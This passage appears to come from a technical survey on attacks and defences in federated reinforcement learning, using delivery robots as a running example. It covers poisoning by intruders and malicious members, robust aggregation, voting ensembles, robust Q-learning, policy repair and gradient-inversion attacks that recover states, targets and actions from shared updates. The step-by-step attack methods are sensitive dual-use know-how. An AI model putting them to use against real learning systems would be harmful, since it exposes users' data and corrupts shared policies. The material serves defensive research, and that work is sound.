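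Owners should keep the oldest trusted record and compare the current environment with both that record and data from recent months. This will cause more false alarms from legitimate changes. Statistics alone can't distinguish roadworks from sabotage if both block a route equally often, so someone has to inspect the route as the first step in recovery.

### Comparing environments across agents

Comparing agents with each other can work without an old record. If nine robots succeed on 90% of their short trips and the tenth on 60%, the tenth robot's district is worth inspecting. The agents have to share success counts, which reveal something about their surroundings, though much less than full trajectories would.

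Manipulation is hard to detect because members' environments, as Qi and colleagues point out, are rarely identical. Suppose the true success rates of honest districts vary around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. To keep false alarms at about 1% per district, the coordinator has to tolerate any rate above 0.78. An intruder can then lower a typical district's rate from 0.9 to 0.79 without raising an alarm. Collecting data from more trips does not help, because the coordinator would know the district's rate more precisely but still not know why it is low.

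The coordinator can detect smaller manipulations by comparing changes in success rates instead of the rates themselves. Each agent reports how far its success rate has moved from its own past average, and the coordinator looks for an agent whose change differs from the rest. Snow that slows all ten robots then raises no alarm. If these relative changes normally have a standard deviation of 0.02, an intruder can lower one district's rate by only about 0.05 before crossing the 1% threshold. However, the past average must come from a period without manipulation, and the coordinator can't distinguish an intruder who affects most districts at once from bad weather.

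The change-detection studies above each monitor a single environment, so their error rates do not carry over to this comparison.

### Testing the policy in a clean environment

The coordinator can also run a policy in an environment it controls, such as a simulator or a closed track. Testing the shared policy can reveal damage, and testing each agent's policy separately can help trace it to particular agents. Qi and colleagues propose regular safety assessments of all members, which could take this form.

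Ma and colleagues tested a defense against deliberate reward poisoning by a coalition member. The coordinator ran every submitted policy for ten episodes and weighted it in proportion to its average reward. In a coalition of two, this often gave some protection, but rewards stayed well below those from training without poisoning. The coalition also remained vulnerable in a more complex task with a simulated running robot.

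The delivery example suggests two problems with weighting policies in proportion to reward. On a clean track, an honest policy that takes the short route earns 0.9 per trip and a poisoned one that takes the long route earns 0.7, so the poisoned policy still has 44% of the influence in a coalition of two. If rewards are negative, the worse policy gets more weight. With the travel times from the first example, an honest policy scores −5 and a poisoned one −8, which gives the poisoned policy 62% of the weight.

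Ten episodes are also too few to detect poisoned policies reliably. If the coordinator flags policies that succeed in six or fewer of ten episodes, it will wrongly flag 1.3% of the honest ones but catch only 35% of the poisoned ones. Catching 95% of the poisoned policies at a similar false-alarm rate takes about 53 episodes.

A careful intruder can target situations that the test environment doesn't include. An honest robot may also fail the test because its policy is right for a district where the short route is permanently closed. A robot's transitions should therefore be checked before it is penalized for a low score.

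### Inspecting updates

To look for unusual updates, the coordinator must see each member's update individually, and Raj P V and colleagues note that secure aggregation prevents this. *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023) proposes comparing members' updates over successive intervals and excluding any member whose parameters develop differently. An excluded member can later rejoin.

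The analysis assumes an honest majority and identically distributed data. With suitable settings, the chance of being flagged in one interval is below one half for an honest member and above one half for a malicious one. This guarantee is weak, so the coordinator has to combine results from many intervals. The work concerns dishonest members in ordinary federated learning. In a federation of robots, the data would often not be identically distributed, even without an attack.

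Zheng and Chen's insiders had to disguise their false updates, but an intruder does not, because the robot computes its update correctly from its own trips. The update therefore looks like one from a robot in a difficult district. It is also a noisy summary of those trips. If a robot tries each route half the time and learns by the simple policy gradient, a coordinator that has only the average gradient needs about 510 trips to distinguish a success rate of 0.6 from 0.9. The robot needs about 52, half of them on the short route. A critic would reduce the noise and narrow this gap.

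Accurately detecting compromised devices does not solve the problem either. *CyberForce* (2023), a federated reinforcement learning system that chooses responses to malware, includes a detector trained on normal device behaviour. It correctly classified 99.54% of normal behaviour and detected each tested kind of malware more than 99% of the time. At that accuracy, a device checked once a minute would still produce six or seven false alarms a day. More importantly, the detector is designed to detect infected devices, and an intruder at a gate leaves the robot's software untouched.

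## Training that tolerates manipulation and recovers from it

Some manipulation will escape every check, so a coalition also needs ways to limit the damage. The coordinator can use robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of a few bad ones. The agents can also change how they learn so that honest updates agree more closely and false ones stand out. If manipulation has already produced a bad policy, an agent can try to repair it.

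Researchers designed most of these methods to resist insiders who can send the coordinator anything, and their guarantees usually require fewer than half the agents to be bad. An outsider can't send arbitrary updates but may affect more than half the agents at once by blocking one street.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose five delivery robots report success rates of 0.92, 0.90, 0.89, 0.87 and 0 for the short route. The last robot reports 0 because an intruder has blocked the route in its district. The mean is 0.716, barely above the long route's 0.7. The median, or middle value, is 0.89. The trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest numbers and averages the rest, is 0.887. If an interceptor replaces the 0 with −10, the mean falls to −1.28, while the median and trimmed mean stay the same. With a neural network, the coordinator applies the median or trimmed mean to each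 parameter separately.

The trimmed mean tolerates only as many bad values as it drops from each end. If the intruder also blocks the route of the robot that reported 0.87, one of the two zeros remains after trimming and the trimmed mean falls to 0.60. The median is still 0.89, but blocking a third district would reduce it to 0.

The median offers less protection against an intruder who affects many robots slightly. Suppose ten robots know their own success rates exactly, 0.9 on an unobstructed short route and 0.7 on the long one. To make the coalition prefer the long route, the intruder has to affect this many robots:

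| Rule | Short route still succeeds 60% of the time | Short route never succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping three values from each end | 6 | 4 |
| Median | 6 | 5 |

Robust rules such as the median make complete blocks less effective but partial ones more effective. Suppose six robots report 0.6 and four still report 0.9. The four can outweigh the six under the mean, but the median depends only on the number of robots on each side, so the six determine the result.

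These rules can also harm honest robots in unusual places. If builders have permanently closed the short route in three of the ten districts, the coalition earns more on average by taking the long route, which is what it learns to do under the mean. The median keeps all ten robots on the short route, where three of them earn nothing. *FedStrategist* (2025) reports supervised learning tests with 20 participants, five of them malicious. In these tests, Krum, a robust rule that selects an update close to its neighbours, failed completely when the participants' data differed strongly.

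Robust aggregation has drawbacks even without an attack. If honest reports are normally distributed, the median of many reports has about 25% more error than the mean, so the robots need roughly 57% more data for the same accuracy. The coordinator also has to see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

### A filter and the attack that defeated it

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, proposed a filter made for reinforcement learning. The coordinator finds a median among the agents' gradients and averages only the gradients close to it. It then takes several smaller steps with the help of trajectories that it collects itself. If a share α of K agents is bad, with α below one half, the amount of experience each agent needs grows in proportion to

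$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{K^{2/3}}+\alpha^{4/3}\right),$$

ignoring constants. Here ε is the largest squared gradient length at which training counts as finished. Without bad agents the second term disappears, so the filter costs nothing in this analysis. With a fixed share of bad agents, the second term stays the same however many agents join, so a large coalition eventually gains little from growing.

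The analysis assumes that all agents and the coordinator work in copies of the same environment, so that honest gradients stay within a known distance of the true one. A robot in an unusual district may produce a gradient outside that distance, and the filter would discard it. If an intruder affects most of the robots, the median is likely to fall among the manipulated gradients, and the filter may reject the honest ones. The coordinator's trajectories would not correct this, because the algorithm uses them only to estimate how the gradient changes from one small step to the next. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) extends similar protection to groups of agents that have no coordinator. "Byzantine" is the usual term for agents that may behave arbitrarily.

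*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack that defeats the filter by changing the angle of the combined update. One earlier attack tried to move that update as far as possible, which is not always the most harmful change. Suppose the combined update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Doubling it to (6, 8) moves it by 5 units, but the policy still changes in the right direction. Turning it to (5, 0) moves it by only 4.5 units but changes its direction by 53 degrees. The new attack therefore compares directions alone. If g is the combined update without the attack and ĝ the one with it, the attacker maximises

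$$\left\|\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}-\frac{\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}\right\|.$$

The attacker starts with the honest combined update, scaled to length 1, and shifts every parameter opposite to the way the agents' average would move it. They try larger and smaller shifts to find the one that turns the coordinator's result furthest from the honest direction, then adjust the length of the false update in the same way. The attacker must know the coordinator's rule to calculate its result for each attempt.

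In the tests, nine of the 30 agents were malicious. In pole balancing, the attack reduced the score of a coalition using Fan and colleagues' filter from the maximum of 500 to 101.4. When the attacker knew only the malicious agents' own updates, the score was 242.6. In the spacecraft landing task, the score of a coalition using the median fell from 219.3 to −33.3. An interceptor could carry out this attack if they could forge nine of the 30 updates, but an intruder could not, because the robots' own software computes their updates.

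### Training several policies and letting them vote

The same paper proposes a defence that trains K policies instead of one. The coordinator divides the agents into K groups, using a fixed calculation on their ID numbers. Each group trains its own policy with a robust rule such as the median. When a robot later has to act, it runs all K policies and takes the action that most of them choose.

Each bad agent belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote. Moving that vote from the leading action to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. The chosen action in a given state therefore stays the same as long as the number of bad agents is at most

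$$n'=\left\lfloor\frac{v(x)-v(y)-\mathbb{1}[y<x]}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

Here v(x) and v(y) are the votes for the leading action and the runner-up without an attack, and the last term is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With five groups, a unanimous vote withstands two bad agents anywhere in the coalition, a vote of four to one withstands one, and a vote of three to two withstands none. The theorem guarantees only that the action stays the same, not that it was a good choice.

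For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the robot uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the K proposals. If n′ agents are bad and n′ is less than K/2, the attack can move the result by at most

$$\frac{2w(K-n')}{K-2n'},$$

where w is the largest distance between any group's proposal and the result without an attack. With five groups and two bad agents, this is 6w. If the honest proposals all lie within 2 degrees of their geometric median, the attack could still change the steering by up to 12 degrees without violating the guarantee.

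In experiments, the ensemble withstood many more malicious agents than its guarantee covers. Nine malicious agents spread at random over five groups of six will almost certainly reach at least three groups, which is enough to control a majority if each agent can control its group. The ensemble still scored 500 in pole balancing against the angle-based attack, and it remained effective when 40% of the agents were malicious. This protection depended on the robust rules inside the groups, since groups that used plain averaging remained vulnerable.

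The paper did not test attacks that manipulate environments, which it describes as often impractical. The closest case was an attack in which malicious agents took random actions during training. On a task that involved balancing an inverted pendulum, this attack reduced the score of a single policy trained with the trimmed mean to 152.7, while an ensemble that also used the trimmed mean reached the maximum of 1,000.

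Zheng and Chen later tested ensembles against their own attack, which concentrates on states where the policy is undecided. They placed two compromised agents in each of five groups of six, so the voting guarantee offered no protection. The scores fell by these amounts, averaged over three runs:

| Rule | Landing, one policy | Landing, five policies | Pendulum swing-up, one policy | Pendulum swing-up, five policies | Pole balancing, one policy | Pole balancing, five policies |
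|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter of Fan and colleagues | 288 | 219 | 71 | 195 | 114 | 111 |
| Median | 434 | 176 | 285 | 151 | 43 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 | 174 | 313 | 324 | 6 | 66 |

The ensemble did better in six of the nine comparisons. With only three runs each, the smaller differences mean little. But the large losses in the landing and swing-up tasks show that an ensemble can fail when a third of the agents are compromised.

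When nobody attacks, the main drawback is that each policy learns from fewer agents. If errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, a policy trained by six agents has about 2.2 times the error of one trained by all thirty. In the tests without an attack, however, the ensemble scored comparably to plain averaging across all agents. Each robot also has to store and run five policies.

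Dividing agents by ID number works better against scattered insiders than against an intruder at a shared gate. Four robots that use the gate could end up in four different groups, giving one person influence over four of the five policies. If the coordinator put all four in the same group, the intruder could directly affect only one vote. But groups from different districts would disagree more often, which narrows the lead the guarantee depends on. A group from an unusual district would also keep losing the vote, even if it were right about that district. No grouping helps once the intruder has affected most of the groups.

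### Weighting agents by performance

The rules so far judge agents mainly by comparing them with each other, so they need an honest majority. A coordinator with its own test environment can evaluate each policy independently. Ma and colleagues did this, weighting each policy by its average test reward. The method gave some protection even when one of two agents was poisoned, a case where the median equals the mean. They did not prove that it tolerates any particular share of bad agents.

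Such weights barely reduce a poisoned policy's influence when the rewards are similar, so a coordinator might make the weights depend more steeply on reward. That would also reduce the influence of an honest robot whose policy suits an unusual district. If the intruder has led all ten robots to prefer the long route, they all get the same low score and the weights make no difference. The low scores might alert the coordinator, but it would have no good policy to favour.

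The tests are necessary whether or not anyone attacks. At ten episodes per policy, a coalition of ten robots needs 100 test episodes in every round, or 20,000 over 200 rounds. That many episodes may be easy to run in a simulator but not on a closed track.

### Sending fewer, more reliable updates

Robust rules work better when honest updates resemble each other. A robot's measurement of its success rate on the short route is typically off by about 0.03 after 100 trips and about 0.006 after 2,500. With the smaller error, a false report has to be much closer to the truth to avoid being trimmed.

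Maity and Mitra use this idea in their robust version of federated Q-learning. N agents work in copies of the same environment, and a share ε of them, below one half, may send anything. These bad agents know the environment, the algorithm and everyone's data. Each round has three steps:

1. The coordinator sends out the current table, Q_k, and the agents leave it unchanged while they collect experience.
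2. For every state and action, each agent averages the Q-learning targets from all its visits in that round:

$$d_i(s,a)=\frac{1}{n_i(s,a)}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i(s,a)}\left(r_j+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s'_j,a')\right).$$

3. The coordinator takes a trimmed mean of these averages and moves each entry of the table part of the way towards it.

In ordinary federated Q-learning, each agent updates its own Q-table many times before reporting, so the tables drift apart and false reports become harder to distinguish from honest ones. The earlier *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) uses a median of means, which averages reports within groups and then takes the median of those averages. It assumes that every agent can sample every state and action at each step, while the newer method also works with agents that observe one transition at a time.

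With high probability, the largest error in the final table is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\bar R}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}T}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\varepsilon\right),$$

leaving out logarithms and a term that quickly becomes negligible. T is the number of transitions each agent records, R̄ is the largest possible reward, and λ_min is how often an agent visits its rarest combination of state and action. The 1/√N term is the ordinary error, which shrinks as honest agents join. The ε term is the effect of the bad agents, which shrinks only as each agent collects more data. In a coalition of 100, the two are about equal when 10% of the agents are bad, and in one of 10,000 when 1% are. With no bad agents, the error shrinks at the same rate as in non-robust federated Q-learning.

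Maity and Mitra also prove that, for any method, there is a problem in which the error is at least a constant times εR̄/((1 − γ)√T) with probability at least one quarter. The proof uses problems that have a single state and action and differ only in their average reward. Bad agents send false rewards that make two such problems look identical to the coordinator.

The upper bound covers corrupted next states as well as corrupted rewards, because the theorem allows a bad agent to send any averages. These include the averages a robot honestly computes from the transitions it experiences when an intruder blocks its route. However, the whole robot then counts as bad, even if the intruder has affected only one street. The lower bound covers only corrupted rewards, because it uses a single state and there are no next states to change. It therefore gives no minimum for the damage that an intruder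 limited to changing transitions can do.

If agents visit different parts of the environment, the coordinator trims each entry using only reports from agents that can visit it. Bad agents must then be a minority of the visitors to every state and action. Suppose four of ten robots use a certain gate, which has its own entry in the table. An intruder at that gate affects every report about it, even though the other six robots are unaffected. As Maity and Mitra point out, no algorithm can reliably learn an entry's value if all the agents that observe it are bad.

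The theorem also requires many agents and a lot of data. With four states, two actions, a million transitions per robot and 95% confidence, it requires at least 44 robots. Each robot must visit its rarest combination of state and action about 2,400 times per round. A smaller group may still benefit from the method but can't rely on the proof.

The experiments used large groups of agents, mostly with a small share corrupted. In one simulated task, plain averaging became useless when 0.1% of the agents sent extreme values, while the robust method remained accurate with 1% corrupted. In four standard tasks, including blackjack and crossing a slippery frozen lake, 4,800 agents with 1% corrupted had a smaller error than 1,600 honest agents. The corrupted agents altered their messages but not their environments.

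Consecutive transitions from a moving robot depend on one another, which complicates the proof. Maity and Mitra therefore use only transitions that are far enough apart. In a test with 8,400 transitions per agent, keeping all of them gave an error of 0.02, while keeping one in 140, the spacing required by the theory, gave an error of 5.0. A coalition with limited data would do better to keep every transition and give up the formal guarantee.

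More data would not stop the coordinator from trimming honest reports from unusual environments. It removes random differences between honest reports but leaves the real differences between districts, so an honest robot from a closed district stands out more clearly. Maity and Mitra leave differing environments to future work.

### Repairing a policy after the attack

*Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) presents a method for repairing a policy after an attack has succeeded. The method addresses attacks that change an environment's physical features, such as Xu's changes to hilly ground. Each agent trains its own policy, but the agents jointly train a model of how their environments behave. A poisoned agent can later use this model to learn about its real surroundings from very little experience.

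During preparation, each agent records transitions and divides them into a practice set and a test set. It starts from the shared model's parameters θ, adjusts them slightly using the practice set, and measures how well the adjusted model predicts the test set. The coordinator looks for the starting point that works best after this adjustment:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}L(\text{test}_i,\theta'_i),\qquad \theta'_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\text{practice}_i,\theta),$$

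where L is the prediction error and K the number of agents. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model learns to adapt quickly to new cases. If a route succeeds 90% of the time in one district and 50% in another, a model averaged over equal amounts of data from both would predict 70% everywhere. A meta-learned model would instead start from a point where a few trips are enough to move its prediction towards the right rate.

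As described, the agents send the coordinator only their prediction errors. The coordinator cannot determine how to change θ from these errors alone, so a working system would probably have to send gradients as well and protect them like any other update.

Diagnosis happens before the agent deploys its policy. The agent downloads the shared model, collects a few trajectories in the environment where it will work, and adjusts the model to fit them. The model should then describe this real environment rather than the manipulated one in which the agent was trained.

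To recover, the agent simulates experience with the adjusted model. An agent that learns action values simulates a few steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards and uses its old estimates only for the steps after those. An agent that plans simulates many sequences of actions, repeatedly refines the best tenth of them, takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Both need the reward function, which Xu and colleagues assume the agents know, although an agent could learn it.

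In the main experiment, ten agents crossed hilly ground divided into 25 cells. When one agent was poisoned during preparation, its policy recovered after two episodes in the real environment. An agent that built its own model from the same amount of experience did not recover. When half the agents were poisoned, the method still restored the policy, while a version that used plain federated averaging instead of meta-learning did somewhat worse. When all ten were poisoned, recovery was slightly slower and less complete, and the averaging version failed entirely.

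The method can work without the honest majority of environments that robust aggregation needs, because manipulated ground still shows how height affects movement. But the test with half the agents poisoned was relatively easy. All ten environments had started out identical, so the five unaffected agents had already recorded the ground that the poisoned environments would return to.

In a pole-balancing test, the attacker set the pole length to 0.5 for all ten agents, which then had to balance poles between 0.1 and 0.9 long. Agents that learn action values came close to the maximum score within ten episodes when they used the shared model. Without it, trying to recover left them worse off than keeping the poisoned policy, so simulated experience from a poor model can do further damage. Planning agents benefited from models they had trained alone, but gained much more from the shared one.

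Even without an attack, the coalition has to train and transmit a second model, and each agent has to store transitions and make a few diagnostic trips. The agents' ordinary policy training does not change. Because each agent fits the model to its own surroundings, the method does not have to discard an honest agent from an unusual district. However, the model fits only if that district follows the same general pattern as the others. For example, a model that has learned how slopes slow a robot down may not help when the robot reaches a locked gate.

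Xu and colleagues assume that the federation itself is secure, so their results don't cover a member that sends false information about the shared model. They repaired individual policies, and their experiments don't show whether the method could repair a policy shared by all the agents.

The agent must make its diagnostic trips after the manipulation has ended. If the intruder's obstacles are still there, the agent will learn an accurate model of the blocked street, keep taking the long route, and have to repeat the diagnosis once someone clears the street.

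## How a gradient reveals the experience behind it

In the first policy-gradient example, a courtyard trip contributed −7 to the delivery robot's gradient if the gate was shut and −2 if it was open, while a street trip contributed +4. An eavesdropper who knows the policy and the travel times can therefore work out the route and the state of the gate from this one number.

Averaging a few trips hides little in this case. If the eavesdropper knows how many trips an average covers, and there are no more than ten, they can still work out from the exact average how many trips of each kind the robot made, though not their order. Ambiguity first arises at eleven trips, because eleven trips through an open gate add up to −22, and so do six with the gate shut and five by the street.

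Real policies have thousands of parameters or more, and too many states to try one by one. But a longer gradient gives an eavesdropper more numbers to work with.

### Recovering a state by division

Suppose an agent's state s is a list of sensor readings, and the agent estimates its value with the linear function V(s) = w·s + b. Here w holds one weight per reading, and b is a constant called the bias. The agent compares its estimate with a target y and computes the gradient of the squared error, ½(V(s) − y)². As in Q-learning, it holds the target fixed. If e = V(s) − y is the error (the opposite sign to δ in the first section), then

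$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=e\,s,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial L/\partial w}{\partial L/\partial b}=s.$$

Each weight's gradient is the error times the reading that the weight multiplies. The bias multiplies no reading, so its gradient is the error alone. Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient cancels the error and leaves the readings that make up the state.

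Suppose an agent observes the state (2, −1) and has weights (0.5, 1), a bias of 0 and a target of 0.4. Its estimate is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the error is −0.4. The agent sends a weight gradient of (−0.8, 0.4) and a bias gradient of −0.4. An eavesdropper who divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the state, (2, −1). If the state contained the coordinates of a customer's address, the eavesdropper would now have them.

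The eavesdropper can do this division without knowing the weights or the target. If the agent sends changed parameters instead of a gradient, the eavesdropper needs the model the agent started from but not the learning rate. For example, at a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the weights by (0.08, −0.04) and the bias by 0.04, and the ratio is still (2, −1).

The method fails when the estimate equals the target, because the whole gradient is then zero. It still works when the error is small. An error of −0.0004 gives the same ratio, (2, −1), although rounding or noise would distort it more than with a larger error. If the model has no bias, the eavesdropper sees only (−0.8, 0.4) and can work out the state only up to an unknown scaling factor.

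*A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) traces this ratio to work by Phong and colleagues in 2018. The ratio also applies to neural networks with fully connected layers, in which each neuron multiplies all the layer's inputs by its own weights, sums the results and adds a bias. For a single state, a neuron's weight gradient is the inputs multiplied by some number, and its bias gradient is that same number. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover the input exactly if the network begins with such layers and at least one derivative in each is not zero.

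Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative. The ratio exists only for neurons that the input activates, as Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cutting Through Privacy*. If a robot has a camera, its network usually starts with convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image. The ratio at the first fully connected layer then gives the output of those filters, not the image.

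### The reward and the next state

An eavesdropper who also has the shared model can calculate the estimate, 0, and subtract the error, −0.4, to get the target, 0.4. But the target combines two unknown quantities, the reward and the value of the next state:

$$y=r+\gamma V(s').$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.4 followed by a state worth 0 gives the same target, 0.4, as a reward of −0.5 followed by a state worth 1. Even knowing that the reward was −0.5 would not identify the next state, because infinitely many states, including (2, 0) and (0, 1), are worth 1 under these weights.

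This ambiguity arises because the agent holds the target fixed, so the reward and next state affect the gradient only through a single number. He and Anle call a reconstruction a pseudo-solution if it matches the gradient but does not fit the environment's real transitions. For example, the reconstructed next state might be impossible to reach from the reconstructed state.

An attacker who knows the task can resolve the ambiguity. For example, when the delivery robot takes the courtyard, a target of −14 shows that the gate was shut, because an open gate would give −4. If a transition ends the trip, the target equals the reward because there is no next value.

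He and Anle build such knowledge into the search for a matching transition by adding three penalties. The first grows as the reconstructed state moves away from the typical state, and the second applies if the reward falls outside its possible range. The third measures how far the reconstructed next state is from the one their separately trained model predicts.

These penalties rule out many wrong answers but can also rule out the right one. An unusual state incurs the first penalty even if it is correct, and He and Anle's reconstructions got worse when they gave this penalty the highest weight they tested. A model that predicts a single next state also handles random outcomes poorly. At the courtyard gate, it might predict an open gate every time, even on the one trip in ten when the gate was shut.

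### What averaging hides

Suppose the agent averages its gradient over two transitions, the one above and another with state (0, 3) and error 0.6. The average weight gradient is (−0.4, 1.1) and the average bias gradient is 0.1. Dividing the first by the second gives (−4, 11), which matches neither state.

In general, the ratio is a mixture of the states in which each one counts in proportion to its error:

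$$\frac{\sum_i e_i s_i}{\sum_i e_i}.$$

In this example, the first state has a share of −2 and the second a share of 3. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) points out that the shares always add up to 1. With two states, the ratio therefore lies on the line through them. Here it lies beyond (0, 3) because the errors have opposite signs. If the errors cancel exactly, the ratio doesn't exist, but the weight gradient still shows the direction of the line.

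The eavesdropper gets three numbers from one linear value function, but the two states and their errors make six unknowns. A network layer provides many more numbers because each neuron mixes the same two states in a different ratio. Two neurons with different ratios are enough to determine the line through the two states. Bouros and Liavas use this to narrow the search for the original inputs. They also note that the number of independent directions in a layer's weight gradients usually reveals how many inputs the agent averaged.

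A ReLU neuron that is active for only one state in the batch gets its whole gradient from that state, so its ratio is exactly that state rather than an average. If each neuron independently has an even chance of being active for each state, the chance that it is active for exactly one of n states is n/2ⁿ. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, that would be about 156 neurons for a batch of five states and about ten for a batch of ten, but probably none for a batch of 20. An eavesdropper can recognise such neurons when several of them have the same ratio.

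*SPEAR* (2024) combines neurons to separate larger batches. It looks for n − 1 neurons that are all inactive for the same state, because such a set determines one column of the matrix that undoes the mixing. The attacker cannot see which neurons were inactive, so the algorithm picks sets at random. A set is promising if the resulting column implies a zero gradient for about half the layer's neurons, as expected with ReLU. Roughly one random set in 26,000 works for 20 states and one in 670,000 for 25, so the search soon becomes too slow. *SPEAR++* (2025) uses optimisation to search for these zeros directly and can handle batches about ten times as large if the layer is wide enough.

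If the agent uses plain gradient descent, the total change in the first layer's weights is still a mixture of inputs after several local steps, because each step adds multiples of the inputs to those weights. The amount of data matters more than the number of local steps. Tun and colleagues' robots take more steps in their environment between updates than an update has numbers, so the update cannot determine every state they passed through. An agent that sends an update after every few environment steps gets much less protection from averaging.

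### Searching for data that fit the gradient

When division does not give the answer, an eavesdropper can search for data that would have produced the same gradient. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), the work by Zhu, Liu and Han that Qi and colleagues cite, describes this method, known as gradient matching. For a value function, it works as follows:

1. Guess a state and a target at random.
2. Use a copy of the shared model to compute the gradient that this guess would produce.
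3. Measure the mismatch with the intercepted gradient, for example as the squared distance between the two.
4. Change the guess slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch most quickly.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the mismatch stops shrinking.

The model's parameters stay the same, and only the guess changes. In the linear example, suppose the eavesdropper starts with the state (1, 1) and the target 1. The estimate is 1.5 and the error 0.5, so all three entries of the guessed gradient are 0.5. The intercepted gradient, with the bias entry last, is (−0.8, 0.4, −0.4), which gives a mismatch of 1.3² + 0.1² + 0.9² = 2.51. One step of size 0.1 changes the guess to the state (0.64, 0.53) and the target 1.46, and the mismatch falls to 0.74. The mismatch reaches zero only at the true state (2, −1) and target 0.4.

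If the eavesdropper guesses a reward and next state instead of a target, many combinations give a mismatch of zero. The search's starting point determines which combination it finds.

Geiping and colleagues compare the directions of the two gradients instead of the distance between them:

$$1-\frac{\langle g',g\rangle}{\lVert g'\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert},$$

where g is the intercepted gradient and g′ the guessed one. They argue that a gradient's length mainly reflects how well the model already fits the data, while its direction carries more information about the input. For images, they add a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because real images are mostly smooth.

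Reinforcement learning complicates the second step because the loss can depend on targets or returns that the eavesdropper doesn't know. In *Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, Li, Ding and Zhao (2023) avoid guessing them by using the bias gradient of the last layer. For a single state, this gradient equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, so an attacker can take the derivative from the intercepted gradient and pass it back through the network for any guessed state. In the linear example, the attacker knows that the error is −0.4 and only has to find the state. The guess (1, 1) gives the gradient (−0.4, −0.4, −0.4).

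Matching directions doesn't determine the size of the error, so Li, Ding and Zhao calculate it from the gradient's length. An error of 1 at state (2, −1) would give the gradient (2, −1, 1), which has length 2.45. The intercepted gradient has length 0.98, so the size of the error is 0.98/2.45 = 0.4. The bias gradient is negative, so the error is −0.4, and subtracting it from the estimate gives the target. This also works for a deep network if the reconstructed state is accurate enough.

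The search can still stop at a wrong answer that no small change improves. According to *A Survey on Gradient Inversion*, deeper networks can have more of these wrong answers, and larger batches make reconstruction harder. A poor starting guess can also prevent the search from converging, so attackers may run it several times from different guesses.

How much a gradient reveals also depends on the stage of training. Geiping and colleagues could still recover recognisable pictures from the gradients of trained image classifiers, but the reconstructions looked more like typical examples of each class and often had objects in the wrong place. A reconstructed room might therefore contain the right kinds of furniture in the wrong positions.

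### Reading the action from the last layer

An eavesdropper can often identify the action without any search. In a Q-network, the last layer has one output per action, and the error involves only the action the agent took. If the agent took the second of three actions and the error was −0.4, the last layer's bias gradient is (0, −0.4, 0). Li, Ding and Zhao identify the action from the position of the only non-zero entry. When the gradient covers several transitions, they suggest trying combinations of actions to see which fits best, because more entries may be non-zero.

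A policy network has a different pattern. Its last layer gives each action k a score ℓₖ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The loss for taking action a is −A log πₐ. The advantage, A, measures how much better the result was than the critic expected. Since log πₐ equals ℓₐ minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, its derivative with respect to ℓₖ is −πₖ, plus 1 if k is the action taken. Multiplying by −A gives

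$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_k}=A\,\big(\pi_k-\mathbb{1}[k=a]\big).$$

Suppose the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the agent takes the second action and the advantage is 1. The derivatives are then (0.5, −0.7, 0.2). They always add up to zero, so the entry for the action taken is as large as the others combined, with the opposite sign. With three or more actions, it is therefore the largest in absolute size. A negative advantage reverses every sign, but the second entry is still the largest in absolute size. *iDLG* (2020) describes a similar rule for classifiers, which identifies an example's label from the signs of the last layer's gradient.

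The eavesdropper can see this pattern without a bias gradient. The gradient of each weight in the last layer is one of these derivatives times the activation that the weight multiplies. ReLU activations are never negative, so summing the weight gradients for each action preserves the derivatives' signs and order. With activations of (1, 0, 2), the totals are (1.5, −2.1, 0.6).

Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this identifies the action exactly under the following conditions:

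- The advantage is not zero.
- The policy is not deterministic, so the action taken had a probability below 1.
- The activations feeding the last layer are non-negative and not all zero.
- The critic does not use the policy's last layer.
- Any entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random, is small enough.

They give a sufficient limit for the entropy bonus. If c is its weight, D the difference between the highest and lowest scores and π_max the highest probability, the rule still works when

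$$2\,c\,D\,\pi_{\max}<|A|\,\Big(1-\pi_a+\min_{k\neq a}\pi_k\Big).$$

In the example, D is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, so the left side is 0.92c and the right side is 0.9|A|. With a typical bonus weight of 0.01, any advantage above about 0.01 in absolute value satisfies the condition. At an advantage of 1, the bonus changes the derivatives only to about (0.502, −0.701, 0.199). But at an advantage of 0.001, the first entry would become the largest and point to the wrong action.

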